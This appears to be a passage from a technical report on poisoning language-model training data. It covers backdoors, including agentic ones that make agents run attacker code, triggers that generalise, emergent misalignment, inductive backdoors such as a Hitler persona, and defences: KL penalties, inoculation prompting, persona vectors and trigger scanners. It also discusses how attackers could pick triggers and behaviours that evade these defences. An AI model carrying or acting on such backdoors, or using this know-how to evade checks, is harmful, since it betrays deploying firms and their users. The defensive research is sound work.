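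A likely reason is that the trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, so no amount of clean text directly contradicts the poisoned documents. However, in a second experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

The fine-tuning results are closer to the payments firm's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The firm therefore can't dilute a dishonest vendor's records by buying more from honest ones. The model kept refusing when the trigger was missing or when a similar-looking phrase replaced it, so an ordinary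 safety test would not have detected the attack.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure but does little harm. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more trouble planting backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or bypass its safety training. Nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant in models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also didn't put their poisoned pretrained models through realistic safety training, which might have removed the backdoor.

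### Does the backdoor survive later training?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which up to 0.1% was poison. Three stages of clean training then turned each model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's code.

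The more effective of two triggers was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name. With it, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle agent and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% result, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 93%. That rate is still serious for a deployed agent, which may encounter the trigger many times.

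The attack also used far more poisoned documents than the 250 Souly and colleagues used. At the lowest rate they tried, Hu and colleagues used 2,500. Scaling up from that, the 0.1% rate that gave the strong results was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues used. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run, and the results at the lowest rates didn't fall steadily as the number of poisoned documents decreased.

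The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive clean post-training and that ordinary tests may not reveal it. Without the trigger, at most 0.06% of the poisoned models' replies contained the command, and their scores on general benchmarks matched those of clean models. The experiment does not show that 250 web pages can plant a working command in a commercial agent.

### Triggers that the data never contained

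Blocking a trigger phrase found in the training data may not disable a backdoor, because the model can learn the general pattern behind the phrase. After the first stage of post-training, file paths absent from the poisoned data triggered the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model almost as often (92.0%) as those in it (92.2%).

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, report a similar result for classifiers. They poisoned the training data with one trigger, then attacked the finished model with a family of other triggers that it had never seen. The new triggers had a high success rate, only slightly below the original's. Their success depended on producing numbers inside the model similar to those the original produced. The researchers chose the variants with the help of a substitute model, so the result shows that an attacker can find variants that work, but not that most variants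 do.

Other backdoors generalise less. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger cites a numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers tested 42 phrases of ten kinds and found that the model had learned something narrower than they expected. They had thought it would respond to any technical authority followed by a section number. Souly and colleagues' models also ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. One explanation for the difference is that Hu and colleagues' poison contained many different paths, so the model could learn what they had in common, while the other two experiments each trained on a single phrase.

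After removing a backdoor, the payments firm should therefore also test inputs similar to the trigger. For the fraud scorer, this means varying the amount, timing and account details of any suspicious group of past payments, and checking whether the scorer approves the variants too.

### Changing one subject by poisoning another

Attackers can also leave the subject they want to affect out of the training data. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) attacked datasets that teach models to reason. Each record contains a question, a written-out chain of reasoning and a final answer. In some records, the researchers altered the reasoning but kept the question and the correct answer. In one example, altered reasoning about organic chemistry made a model give biased recommendations when users asked about online privacy.

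In tests on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on subjects absent from training. Checking the final answers would find nothing wrong, and the poisoned data improved the models' scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 10–15%. That gain probably came from the sound reasoning left in the data, but a buyer would see a dataset that makes the model better. The unwanted content was in the reasoning, so a careful reader could in principle have found it.

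### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley's research group discovered by accident that language models fine-tuned on insecure code began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. It is one kind of narrow-to-broad generalisation, in which fine-tuning on one subject changes a model's behaviour on many others.

The original test had only eight questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them harmfully. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before each fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal numbers for every test prompt and measured how far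 they were from the average for the training prompts. Afterwards, another language model rated how evil each reply was, from 0 to 100.

Prompts closer to the training data got more evil replies, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73. As a control, Li and colleagues scored the original models in the same way and found almost no correlation (−0.07), so the nearby prompts weren't already more likely to get evil answers. The −0.73 probably somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from the layer that gave the best correlation for each model, and apparently from scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. The automatic scores also agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.60).

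Li and colleagues then changed the format of the data while keeping the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They argue that advice has a stronger effect because it resembles the test questions. But misalignment apparently also fell when they turned insecure code into advice, which their explanation would not predict. The rewriting may have removed something that contributed to the misalignment.

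Other researchers have found patterns that make the effect less mysterious. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject. They then compared how often each behaviour appeared within that subject and outside it. After a transformation called the probit, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, the two rates fell roughly on a straight line:

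probit(rate outside) = α + β · probit(rate inside).

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of questions on the trained subject would then do so for 54% of questions on the other subject. If the first rate were 50%, the second would be 31%. For unsafe medical advice and do-it-yourself questions, one line fitted all five models closely (an R² of 0.97). Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 across unsafe behaviours. One model, OLMo, barely followed the pattern in some cases.

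The effect also occurs with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its own replies instead of training it on written examples. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) rewarded two models for harmful replies in a single category, and the models became about as harmful in the other categories as in that one, with privacy as the main exception.

### Harmless records that add up to something else

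In the experiments above, at least some of the training data contained the bad behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) showed that the data doesn't need to contain it. They began by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant replies with a name that people used in the 19th century but don't use now. The model then often behaved as if it were living in that century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and told users that the United States had 38 states, which was last true in 1889.

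Two similar experiments changed the model's political behaviour. Training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model act as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. When the researchers trained it to name only Israeli dishes, it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

The researchers then designed an attack dataset of 90 facts about a person, such as a liking for Wagner, that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Each fact is harmless and true of many other people, but the combination is neither. If ten independent facts each hold for one person in ten, all ten hold for only one in ten billion, so together they would probably identify one person. The fine-tuned model connected the facts, took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Someone screening the records one at a time would have had no obvious reason to reject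 any.

In a more covert version, the researchers gave the biographical records distinctive formatting and mixed them with examples of normal behaviour, which made up 97% of the data. The model then behaved like Hitler only when a request used that formatting. Like an ordinary trigger, the formatting appears in the training data, but the harmful behaviour doesn't.

Subliminal learning is another case in which a reader of the training data would see nothing wrong. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that behaviour can pass from one model to another through number sequences that the first model generates. The payments firm should therefore ask its vendor whether a language model wrote any of the conversations and, if so, which one.

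### Inductive backdoors

In an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off appears in the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues built one from the *Terminator* films, in which the same actor plays a killer robot and, in the sequels, a protective one. They fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that match the protective robot. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the killer's goals. The model had learned the link between 1984 and the killer before fine-tuning, so the new data only had to make it identify with the character.

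Their second inductive backdoor used US presidents. Each trigger was a random-looking string of digits with a president's number in a fixed position, and the model was meant to respond by acting like that president. The researchers trained the model on some presidents and tested it on the others. In some training runs the model learned the rule and applied it to the unseen presidents, while in others, which differed only in their random seed, it didn't. In the successful runs, accuracy on the unseen presidents jumped from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data. The training loss showed no matching change, so engineers monitoring it, as they normally do, would have seen nothing unusual.

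These failures are a problem for anyone who tests a dataset by training on it once. Suppose a planted behaviour emerges in one run out of three. A single trial run would miss it 67% of the time, and three would all miss it 30% of the time. The firm would need eight runs to get the chance of a miss below 5%. It also has to test the copy it will deploy, since the behaviour might have emerged in that copy.

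### Why 208 bird names could change everything else

Betley and colleagues explain the bird experiment with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = prior odds × (probability of the data under the first hypothesis ÷ probability of the data under the second).

The first hypothesis is that the assistant has a 19th-century persona, and the second is that it is a modern assistant. The researchers use "persona" to mean any collection of characters and habits that fit the period, not necessarily one consistent person. Suppose that each archaic answer has a probability of 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.001 under the second. These numbers are invented, but a modern assistant would rarely give an archaic name. Each answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the 19th-century persona by 500, so 208 answers multiply them by 500²⁰⁸, or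 about 10⁵⁶¹. Even if the model had started with odds of a trillion to one against the persona, five answers would have been enough to overcome them.

This explains why the model stops behaving like a modern assistant when it names birds, but not why it also changes on other subjects. A third hypothesis is that the assistant has a 19th-century persona only when somebody asks about birds. It gives each training answer the same probability of 0.5, so its ratio to the general 19th-century persona is

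(0.5 ÷ 0.5)²⁰⁸ = 1.

Both hypotheses predict the archaic bird names equally well, so the data don't change the odds between them, and adding a million more names wouldn't help. Only the prior, meaning the model's bias before training on the data, can separate them. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in predictors of eye pressure, but here an attacker can choose which ambiguity to exploit.

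The calculation also suggests a defence. Suppose the prior favours the general persona by a million to one, and the firm adds ordinary questions on other subjects, with modern answers, to the training data. If each modern answer has a probability of 0.5 under the birds-only hypothesis and 0.01 under the general one, it shifts the odds towards birds-only by a factor of 50. Four such answers shift the odds by a factor of 6.25 million, enough to reverse them. A real network doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so it might need many more.

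Unfortunately, the version of the Hitler experiment with distinctive formatting already included many ordinary examples. They count against the hypothesis "behave like Hitler all the time", but not against "behave like Hitler when the formatting appears", which also predicts normal answers to normally formatted questions. Only well-behaved examples that use the formatting and cover other subjects would count against the second hypothesis. The firm could write some if it noticed the formatting.

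### Evidence about the prior

Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may favour the general persona because it was trained on many texts by people from the 19th century and none by people who belong to that century only when they talk about birds. The model would then already be able to represent the general persona, and fine-tuning would only have to select it. Their fine-tuning also changed the model only slightly, using a small set of added weights, which makes it harder for the model to learn something new. They present this explanation as speculation and haven't tested it.

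The most direct evidence comes from a different dataset, of bad medical advice. In experiments that Betley and colleagues cite, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared models that were misaligned in general with models misaligned only on medicine. To perform equally well on the training data, the narrow models needed larger changes to their weights. If training tends to make small changes, it would be more likely to produce the broad version. Nobody in that work ran the same test on the bird names, and a difference in size still wouldn't explain why training has that tendency.

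Betley and colleagues also examined the internal features of the model that had learned to name Israeli dishes. Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to Israel in general, but not those related to Israeli food. This is what one would expect if the model had selected a broad concept it already had.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also supports the idea that the starting model matters, but suggests that its prior isn't simple. Researchers applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction switched several times over the course of pretraining. Since the fine-tuning data were the same, the difference must have come mainly from the starting points. If the prior simply reflected how much relevant text the model had read, it should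 have changed more smoothly. The researchers suspect that the internal structures that support this sort of generalisation can suddenly break and later recover.

The Bayesian account also doesn't easily explain the failed runs in the presidents experiment. The prior and the data were the same in every run, so an ideal Bayesian learner would have reached the same conclusion every time. Randomness in training evidently affects the result too.

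Li and colleagues' distance results are evidence against a complete change of persona, at least in emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning gave the model an evil character, its replies to distant prompts should be as evil as its replies to nearby ones. The team found roughly this pattern when they told an unmodified model to be evil, as its replies showed no trend with distance. The fine-tuned models' replies became less evil with distance, so the models may have learned something between the two extremes, such as giving bad answers to questions that look like requests for advice. Li and colleagues didn't test the bird names or the other datasets of harmless facts, except one about unpopular tastes in music and art, so it is unknown whether those effects also fade with distance.

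*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work did not explain why narrow fine-tuning produces consistent changes in behaviour rather than a scatter of unrelated errors. The Bayesian account gives a reasonable explanation after the fact, but the firm can't use it to predict which persona a model will infer from a new dataset. Betley and colleagues doubt that anyone will easily find a general theory that makes such predictions.

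### Have other researchers reproduced these results?

Emergent misalignment has appeared in many models besides the original ones. Li and colleagues reproduced it in versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. Mukherjee and colleagues found unsafe behaviour spreading in Llama and in Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture. The size of the effect varies a lot between models and datasets.

There is less independent evidence on harmless data. Betley and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on several open models, so the results are unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of GPT-4.1. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a version of the German-cities experiment on Qwen3-14B. The training data linked numbers to city names and contained no nationalist text, yet the model produced German nationalist statements and references to the imperial and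 Nazi eras without being asked for them. However, the researchers needed a model with this behaviour for a different study and checked for it before using the model, so their result shows that the effect can occur in Qwen, but not how often an attempt fails.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes a test of an inductive backdoor that made a model favour Israel when a prompt contained a certain date. The researchers had found a set of internal features that many ordinary backdoors share. In this model, those features were only weakly active, and changing them didn't reliably remove the bias. Two other features, specific to Hebrew text and to Israel, did control it. This fits the idea that an inductive backdoor uses concepts the model already has. The result also means that a scanner designed for ordinary backdoors may miss an inductive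 one.

### How practical is this for an attacker?

Betley and colleagues didn't test realistic attacks. They controlled all of the fine-tuning data, whereas a vendor may supply only part of the payments firm's. They also didn't try to plant these behaviours in pretraining data, or test whether existing methods of screening data and scanning models would catch them. They expect inoculation prompting to help, but it requires knowing which behaviour to prevent. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation prompting can create unintended backdoors.

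Attackers find the outcome as hard to predict as everyone else does. But the payments firm built its assistant from a published model, so a dishonest vendor can download the same model, fine-tune it on various datasets and keep the dataset that works best. He doesn't know the firm's other data or its training settings, although that would matter less if the effect appeared in most of his trials under a range of settings.

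An attacker's choice of method also depends on his goals. A vendor who wants the assistant to help with fraud gains little from making it act as if it were 1880. An ordinary backdoor gives him more control and probably needs only a few hundred records, so he would usually try that first. Inductive backdoors are more attractive if the firm reads its data carefully. They also suit an attacker who only wants to embarrass the firm, since almost any offensive persona will do.

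The firm still has the advantage of acting after the attacker, which is why Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders. The table shows what each of these attacks leaves for defenders to find.

| Attack | What the records reveal | What to test in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | The trigger and the response, possibly in only a few hundred records | Put phrases that recur in one vendor's records into unrelated requests |
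| Backdoor that responds to variants | Some of the triggers | Try relatives of any trigger found, and repeat after removing the backdoor |
| Altered reasoning | Odd remarks within the reasoning, though the answers are correct | Ask about other subjects, and look for products or claims that keep coming up |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad answers on one subject | Ask open-ended questions, starting with ones similar to the data |
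| Harmless facts that suggest a persona | Nothing in any single record, but perhaps a pattern across many | Ask the assistant who it is, what year it is and what it thinks of public figures, with and without any formatting peculiar to some records |
| Inductive backdoor | Neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour | Vary the date, place, names and codes mentioned in the prompt |

For each kind of prompt, the firm needs enough replies to notice a rare behaviour. If the assistant misbehaves in 1% of replies, 300 replies give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Testing 50 dates, places and formats takes 15,000 replies, which the firm can generate cheaply but will need another model to read. The tests will still miss the behaviour if its trigger isn't among the 50, however many replies the firm generates.

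The firm can improve its chances by grouping the records by vendor and format, fine-tuning a separate copy of the model with each group left out, and comparing the copies on the same prompts. If the assistant's opinions about politics change when one vendor's conversations are missing, those conversations are worth reading closely, even if each one looks harmless. The comparison needs several random seeds for each group, since even two copies trained on identical data will differ a little.

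## Predicting and limiting the side effects of fine-tuning

The payments firm has bought the vendor's conversations but hasn't trained on them yet. The tests described so far all need trained copies of the assistant, and a thorough comparison needs many. It would be cheaper to learn before training whether the data are safe to use.

### Why reading the records isn't enough

Screening conversations one at a time removes only those that look bad on their own, but fine-tuning adds up the evidence from all of them. Suppose that each of 200 conversations is 1.1 times as likely to come from an assistant with some unwanted persona as from a normal one. That difference is too small to justify rejecting any one conversation, but by Bayes' rule, the 200 together multiply the odds of the persona by 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

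A careful reader could try to keep a running total instead. But the ratio of 1.1 compares a normal assistant with one particular persona, so the reader would already need to have that persona in mind. Several of the safeguards below have the same weakness.

### Simulating the effect of the data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the task of predicting unwanted behaviour before training Data2Behavior. Their method doesn't change any weights. They run the original model on every training record and save its hidden state (the list of internal numbers at a given layer) at the record's last token. Averaging these over all the records gives one vector h per layer. They then ask the original model test questions, and at each layer they replace its internal numbers a with

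a + αh,

where α sets the strength of the push. If the answers shift towards some preference, they predict that fine-tuning on the records would shift them too.

Shifting a model's activations in a single direction is a reasonable approximation to fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found that those for training prompts and unrelated test prompts had moved in broadly similar directions. It's less clear that the average of the data gives the direction in which training would move them.

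Wang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each built to make a model like one target (pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York). People and language models had screened the records to remove anything related to the target. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, which judged the meaning of the records, predicted any of the four preferences. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target.

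| Target | Original model | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The method predicted the results for pandas and the UK well. For Reagan, it predicted a mild preference, but fine-tuning produced an obsession. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference fell. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the fall probably had little to do with the planted signal. A method that uses only the content of the data can't easily predict a side effect of fine-tuning itself.

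Even the good predictions overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. The firm can't choose α this way, since it doesn't know the right answer. Raising α from 2 to 3 reduced the prediction for Reagan from around 20% to between 0% and 12%, because the model began to produce repetitive nonsense.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on a dataset of harmless instructions, some of which discussed safety, raised its rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 41.85%. The method predicted 47.25% by adding the data's average, but subtracting that average at the same strength gave 48%. If pushing the model in either direction makes it less safe, part of the predicted rise must come from disturbing the model rather than from what the data contain. With a similar dataset that avoided the subject of safety, only adding the average raised the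 rate.

The method also needs adapting for the firm's data. Every record in the four preference datasets carried the signal, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder. If 3% of the conversations are bad, they contribute only 3% of the average, and the firm would need an α about 33 times larger for the same effect. The model breaks down long before that. The firm should therefore compute a separate average for each vendor and each format, so that a small group of odd records isn't diluted by the rest.

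On one graphics processor, the method took about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took between 1,708 and 2,519 seconds. For a single dataset this saves about half an hour, so the firm might as well do the trial fine-tuning. The saving matters when the firm wants to compare many groups of records. Leaving out each of 20 groups in turn, with five random seeds for each, would take about 70 hours of fine-tuning at 2,519 seconds per run, while injecting 20 averages would take about two and a half hours.

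### Asking a model what it would become

A simpler approach is to put a sample of the conversations in the prompt and then ask the model about other subjects. This may reveal some side effects without training, because models often imitate examples in a prompt much as they imitate training data. But it can miss others. Insecure code in the prompt doesn't cause the emergent misalignment that training on it can. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites later experiments by Afonin and colleagues in which bad medical or security advice in the prompt produced misaligned replies at rates of 2–17%, while the rate for insecure code was still zero. A bad result from this test is therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that training on the conversations would be safe.

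Researchers have also tried training a model to make the prediction. They took 100 areas of advice, such as careers and finance, and fine-tuned a copy of a model on slightly harmful advice in each area. They recorded how each copy answered questions about the other areas, then trained a second model to reproduce those answers from only the question and a few of the training examples. A second model with 4 billion parameters predicted the harmfulness of the answers better than untrained prompting did, even for areas it hadn't trained on, but one with half a billion parameters failed.

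These cases were fairly easy, since a person who saw bad career advice in the data might also expect bad financial advice. A harder test is to predict surprising side effects, such as those of fine-tuning on old German city names. After that fine-tuning, a small Qwen model named Poland as a country that suffers from aggression and Germany as an aggressor, but the trained predictor answered Belgium and Montenegro. The researchers couldn't reproduce enough surprising side effects in models of up to 14 billion parameters to test the method properly.

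It may be easier to predict which questions a fine-tuned model will answer harmfully than what it will say. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal numbers for each test question before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answer would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions. Fitting them required scores from a model that had already been fine-tuned, so the firm would still need a trial run, after which it could use the predictions to decide what to test next.

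None of these methods can justify approving the conversations. If a group of records gives a worrying result, the firm can leave it out or read it closely. For the rest, the firm needs safeguards during training.

### Staying close to the original model

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares safeguards that a company could apply during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, then asked them open-ended questions on other subjects.

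One safeguard adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (divergence from the original model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Penalising this divergence during fine-tuning, with a weight of λ = 0.1, cut misaligned answers by more than 90% on average. LDIFS, which instead penalises changes in the model's internal activations, had almost no effect.

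The KL penalty penalizes good and bad changes alike. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic in which the usual operators had swapped meanings. At the easiest altered level, ordinary fine-tuning reached about 30% accuracy, while the model trained with the penalty got nothing right. But the penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers (45% with the penalty, 42% without). A support assistant mostly needs to learn the firm's procedures and tone, which is probably closer to the Faroese test.

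The penalty also uses the original model as the standard of good behaviour, so it does nothing to remove any backdoor in the downloaded weights. Kaczér and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that misalignment can return after a little further training without the penalty, so the firm would have to keep using the penalty in later updates.

### Adding the right ordinary data

Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data gives the model evidence against a broad change of persona, as modern answers would in the bird-name example. Kaczér and colleagues select their extra data on a similar principle. They train several deliberately misaligned models on other datasets, then score each candidate answer by

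(average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) ÷ loss of the aligned model,

with a small constant added to the bottom to stop very low losses from dominating. The loss here is the average surprise per token. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.6 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.6. If the misaligned loss is only 1.1, the score is about 0.1, and the answer would do little to tell the two kinds of model apart.

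Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the model's replies to general questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore removed refusals. Adding 5% of selected data then cut misalignment in the smaller model by 94% and produced fewer incoherent replies than unprotected fine-tuning.

### Supplying the bad behaviour from outside

Other safeguards deliberately push the model towards the unwanted behaviour during training. This works because training only changes the weights to supply what is missing, and the push already supplies that behaviour.

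In inoculation prompting, the trainer uses training prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when the model goes into use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested the method in detail in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), and Wichers and colleagues also proposed it that year. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they told the model in the training prompts that it always speaks Spanish, the finished model answered in English and often in capitals.

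The Bayesian account explains this well. If the prompt asks for 19th-century bird names, a modern assistant that follows instructions would give them too, so the data no longer favour the 19th-century persona. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the data less surprising, which puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In support, they found that an instruction relying on an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

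A sentence describing the model as malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in music and art. But Tan and colleagues found that several prompts could still bring out misalignment in inoculated models, including one that described the model only as writing insecure code and had not been used in training. At the payments firm, customers write part of every prompt, so a fraudster might be able to bring out the misalignment too.

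Persona-vector steering (Chen and colleagues, 2025) does the same thing inside the model. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the trainer has the model answer questions once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful. The persona vector is the average of the model's internal numbers for the evil answers minus the average for the helpful ones. Adding it to the model's internal numbers during training supplies the push toward evil. If fitting the bad records takes a push of 5 units in that direction and the vector provides all 5, the weights don't need to provide any, and the push disappears when the trainer removes the vector.

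Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach and deletes the concept during training. If d is a vector of length 1 that represents the concept, the trainer replaces the internal numbers h with

h − (h·d)d,

which removes the part of h that lies along d. Strengthening the concept at that point can't improve the model's fit to the data, so training has to fit them in some other way. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Casademunt and colleagues (2025) reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold this way in two models of 24 and 32 billion parameters. The work had a high cost in labour. For each model, the researchers had to train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal numbers into more readable features, and people had to interpret the features.

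### Which safeguards worked best

The table averages Kaczér and colleagues' results over their four datasets. It gives the percentage of answers that were misaligned but still coherent.

| Safeguard | Other subjects, 7B model | Other subjects, 32B model | Trained subject, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| 5% random ordinary data | 2.2 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
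| 5% selected ordinary data | 1.0 | 4.5 | 40.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |

Kaczér and colleagues recommend the selected data, but on the larger model it was barely better than random data, and both the KL penalty and the persona vector left fewer misaligned answers. Their recommendation depends partly on the last column. They write for companies that let customers fine-tune models, and they count it as an advantage if a safeguard still lets the model learn what is in the customer's data, even subtly bad answers.

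For the payments firm, good and bad results in that column are reversed. If the vendor's conversations contain bad advice about identity checks, the firm doesn't want the assistant to learn it, and mixing in ordinary data would still let it learn most of it. The persona vector works better for this purpose, but it isn't safe in every kind of training. In a small test of reinforcement learning on maths problems, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a safeguard, but fell to 38% with the vector at the strength used in the table. Inoculation prompting and added data did no harm in that test.

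The firm could first try combining the KL penalty with selected ordinary data, since its task is close to what the model already does. The comparison didn't include this combination, and most scores come from single training runs, so the firm would have to measure the result itself.

### What the firm has to name in advance

A persona vector requires instructions that produce the unwanted behaviour, concept ablation requires somebody to recognise it among the model's features, and inoculation prompting requires the firm to describe it in words. Tan and colleagues found that inoculation prompting depends heavily on what the description says. An instruction saying that the model's code often has subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a similar instruction that didn't mention the errors failed to prevent it.

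This makes the defence easy to evade. A dishonest vendor can assume that the firm will guard against malice and against helping with fraud, and plant something else, such as partisan answers about a foreign war. An "evil" vector may have no effect on those answers. To stop such a vendor, the firm has to anticipate every behaviour worth planting.

Inoculation can help even when the instruction doesn't name the trigger or the behaviour. Tan and colleagues planted a backdoor using 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without it. Inoculation worked when the instruction said only that the model behaved unusually if the prompt contained an unusual token. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger at all were much less effective. An attacker could respond by choosing a trigger that isn't unusual, such as a date.

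The firm can use the KL penalty or random ordinary data without specifying which behaviour it wants to prevent. Selected data require some specification, because the models used to choose them have to be misaligned in a particular way. That misalignment needn't match the attack exactly, since data chosen with models misaligned on medicine, law and security also protected against insecure code. However, all four of Kaczér and colleagues' datasets contained bad answers, so their results don't establish whether any of these safeguards would stop harmless facts from combining to produce a persona. The KL penalty also measures divergence only on the training records, where the planted behaviour may never appear.

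### Can the firm just train more gently?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better learning-rate schedule could teach a model a task without the side effect of misalignment, as it might if the misalignment came from training too fast or in the wrong order. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. None of the schedules (29, according to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) clearly gave better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss.

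They measured this by finding pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other. On 24 questions, the largest gap in alignment score was 16 or 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to about 1 to 4 points, which suggests that most of the gap was noise. In general, the better the model had learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere. The experiment used one model and one dataset, so a good schedule might still exist for other models or datasets.

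Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about stopping training early. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and compared copies saved during training with models trained on secure code. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last copy with no statistically significant difference from the secure-code models had learned 93% of the task on average. Five of the seven had learned at least 90%.

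The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A model can learn most of a task while its loss is still falling, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The subject of the training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the work with medical data, misalignment was harder to separate from the task, and stopping early avoided one form of it in only 67% of cases. Financial advice is probably more like medicine than code in this respect.

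The firm can't pick the stopping point in advance, because the last safe copy came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 of 40. For one model, changing the random seed moved it from step 24 to step 12. The firm would have to test each saved copy, and those tests would still miss a trigger that the test questions don't include.

### Looking for a trigger in the finished model

After training, and ideally also before it on the downloaded weights, the firm can search for backdoors directly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the records that poisoned them. Their scanner works as follows:

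1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. A poisoned model often reproduces some of its poisoned records.
2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
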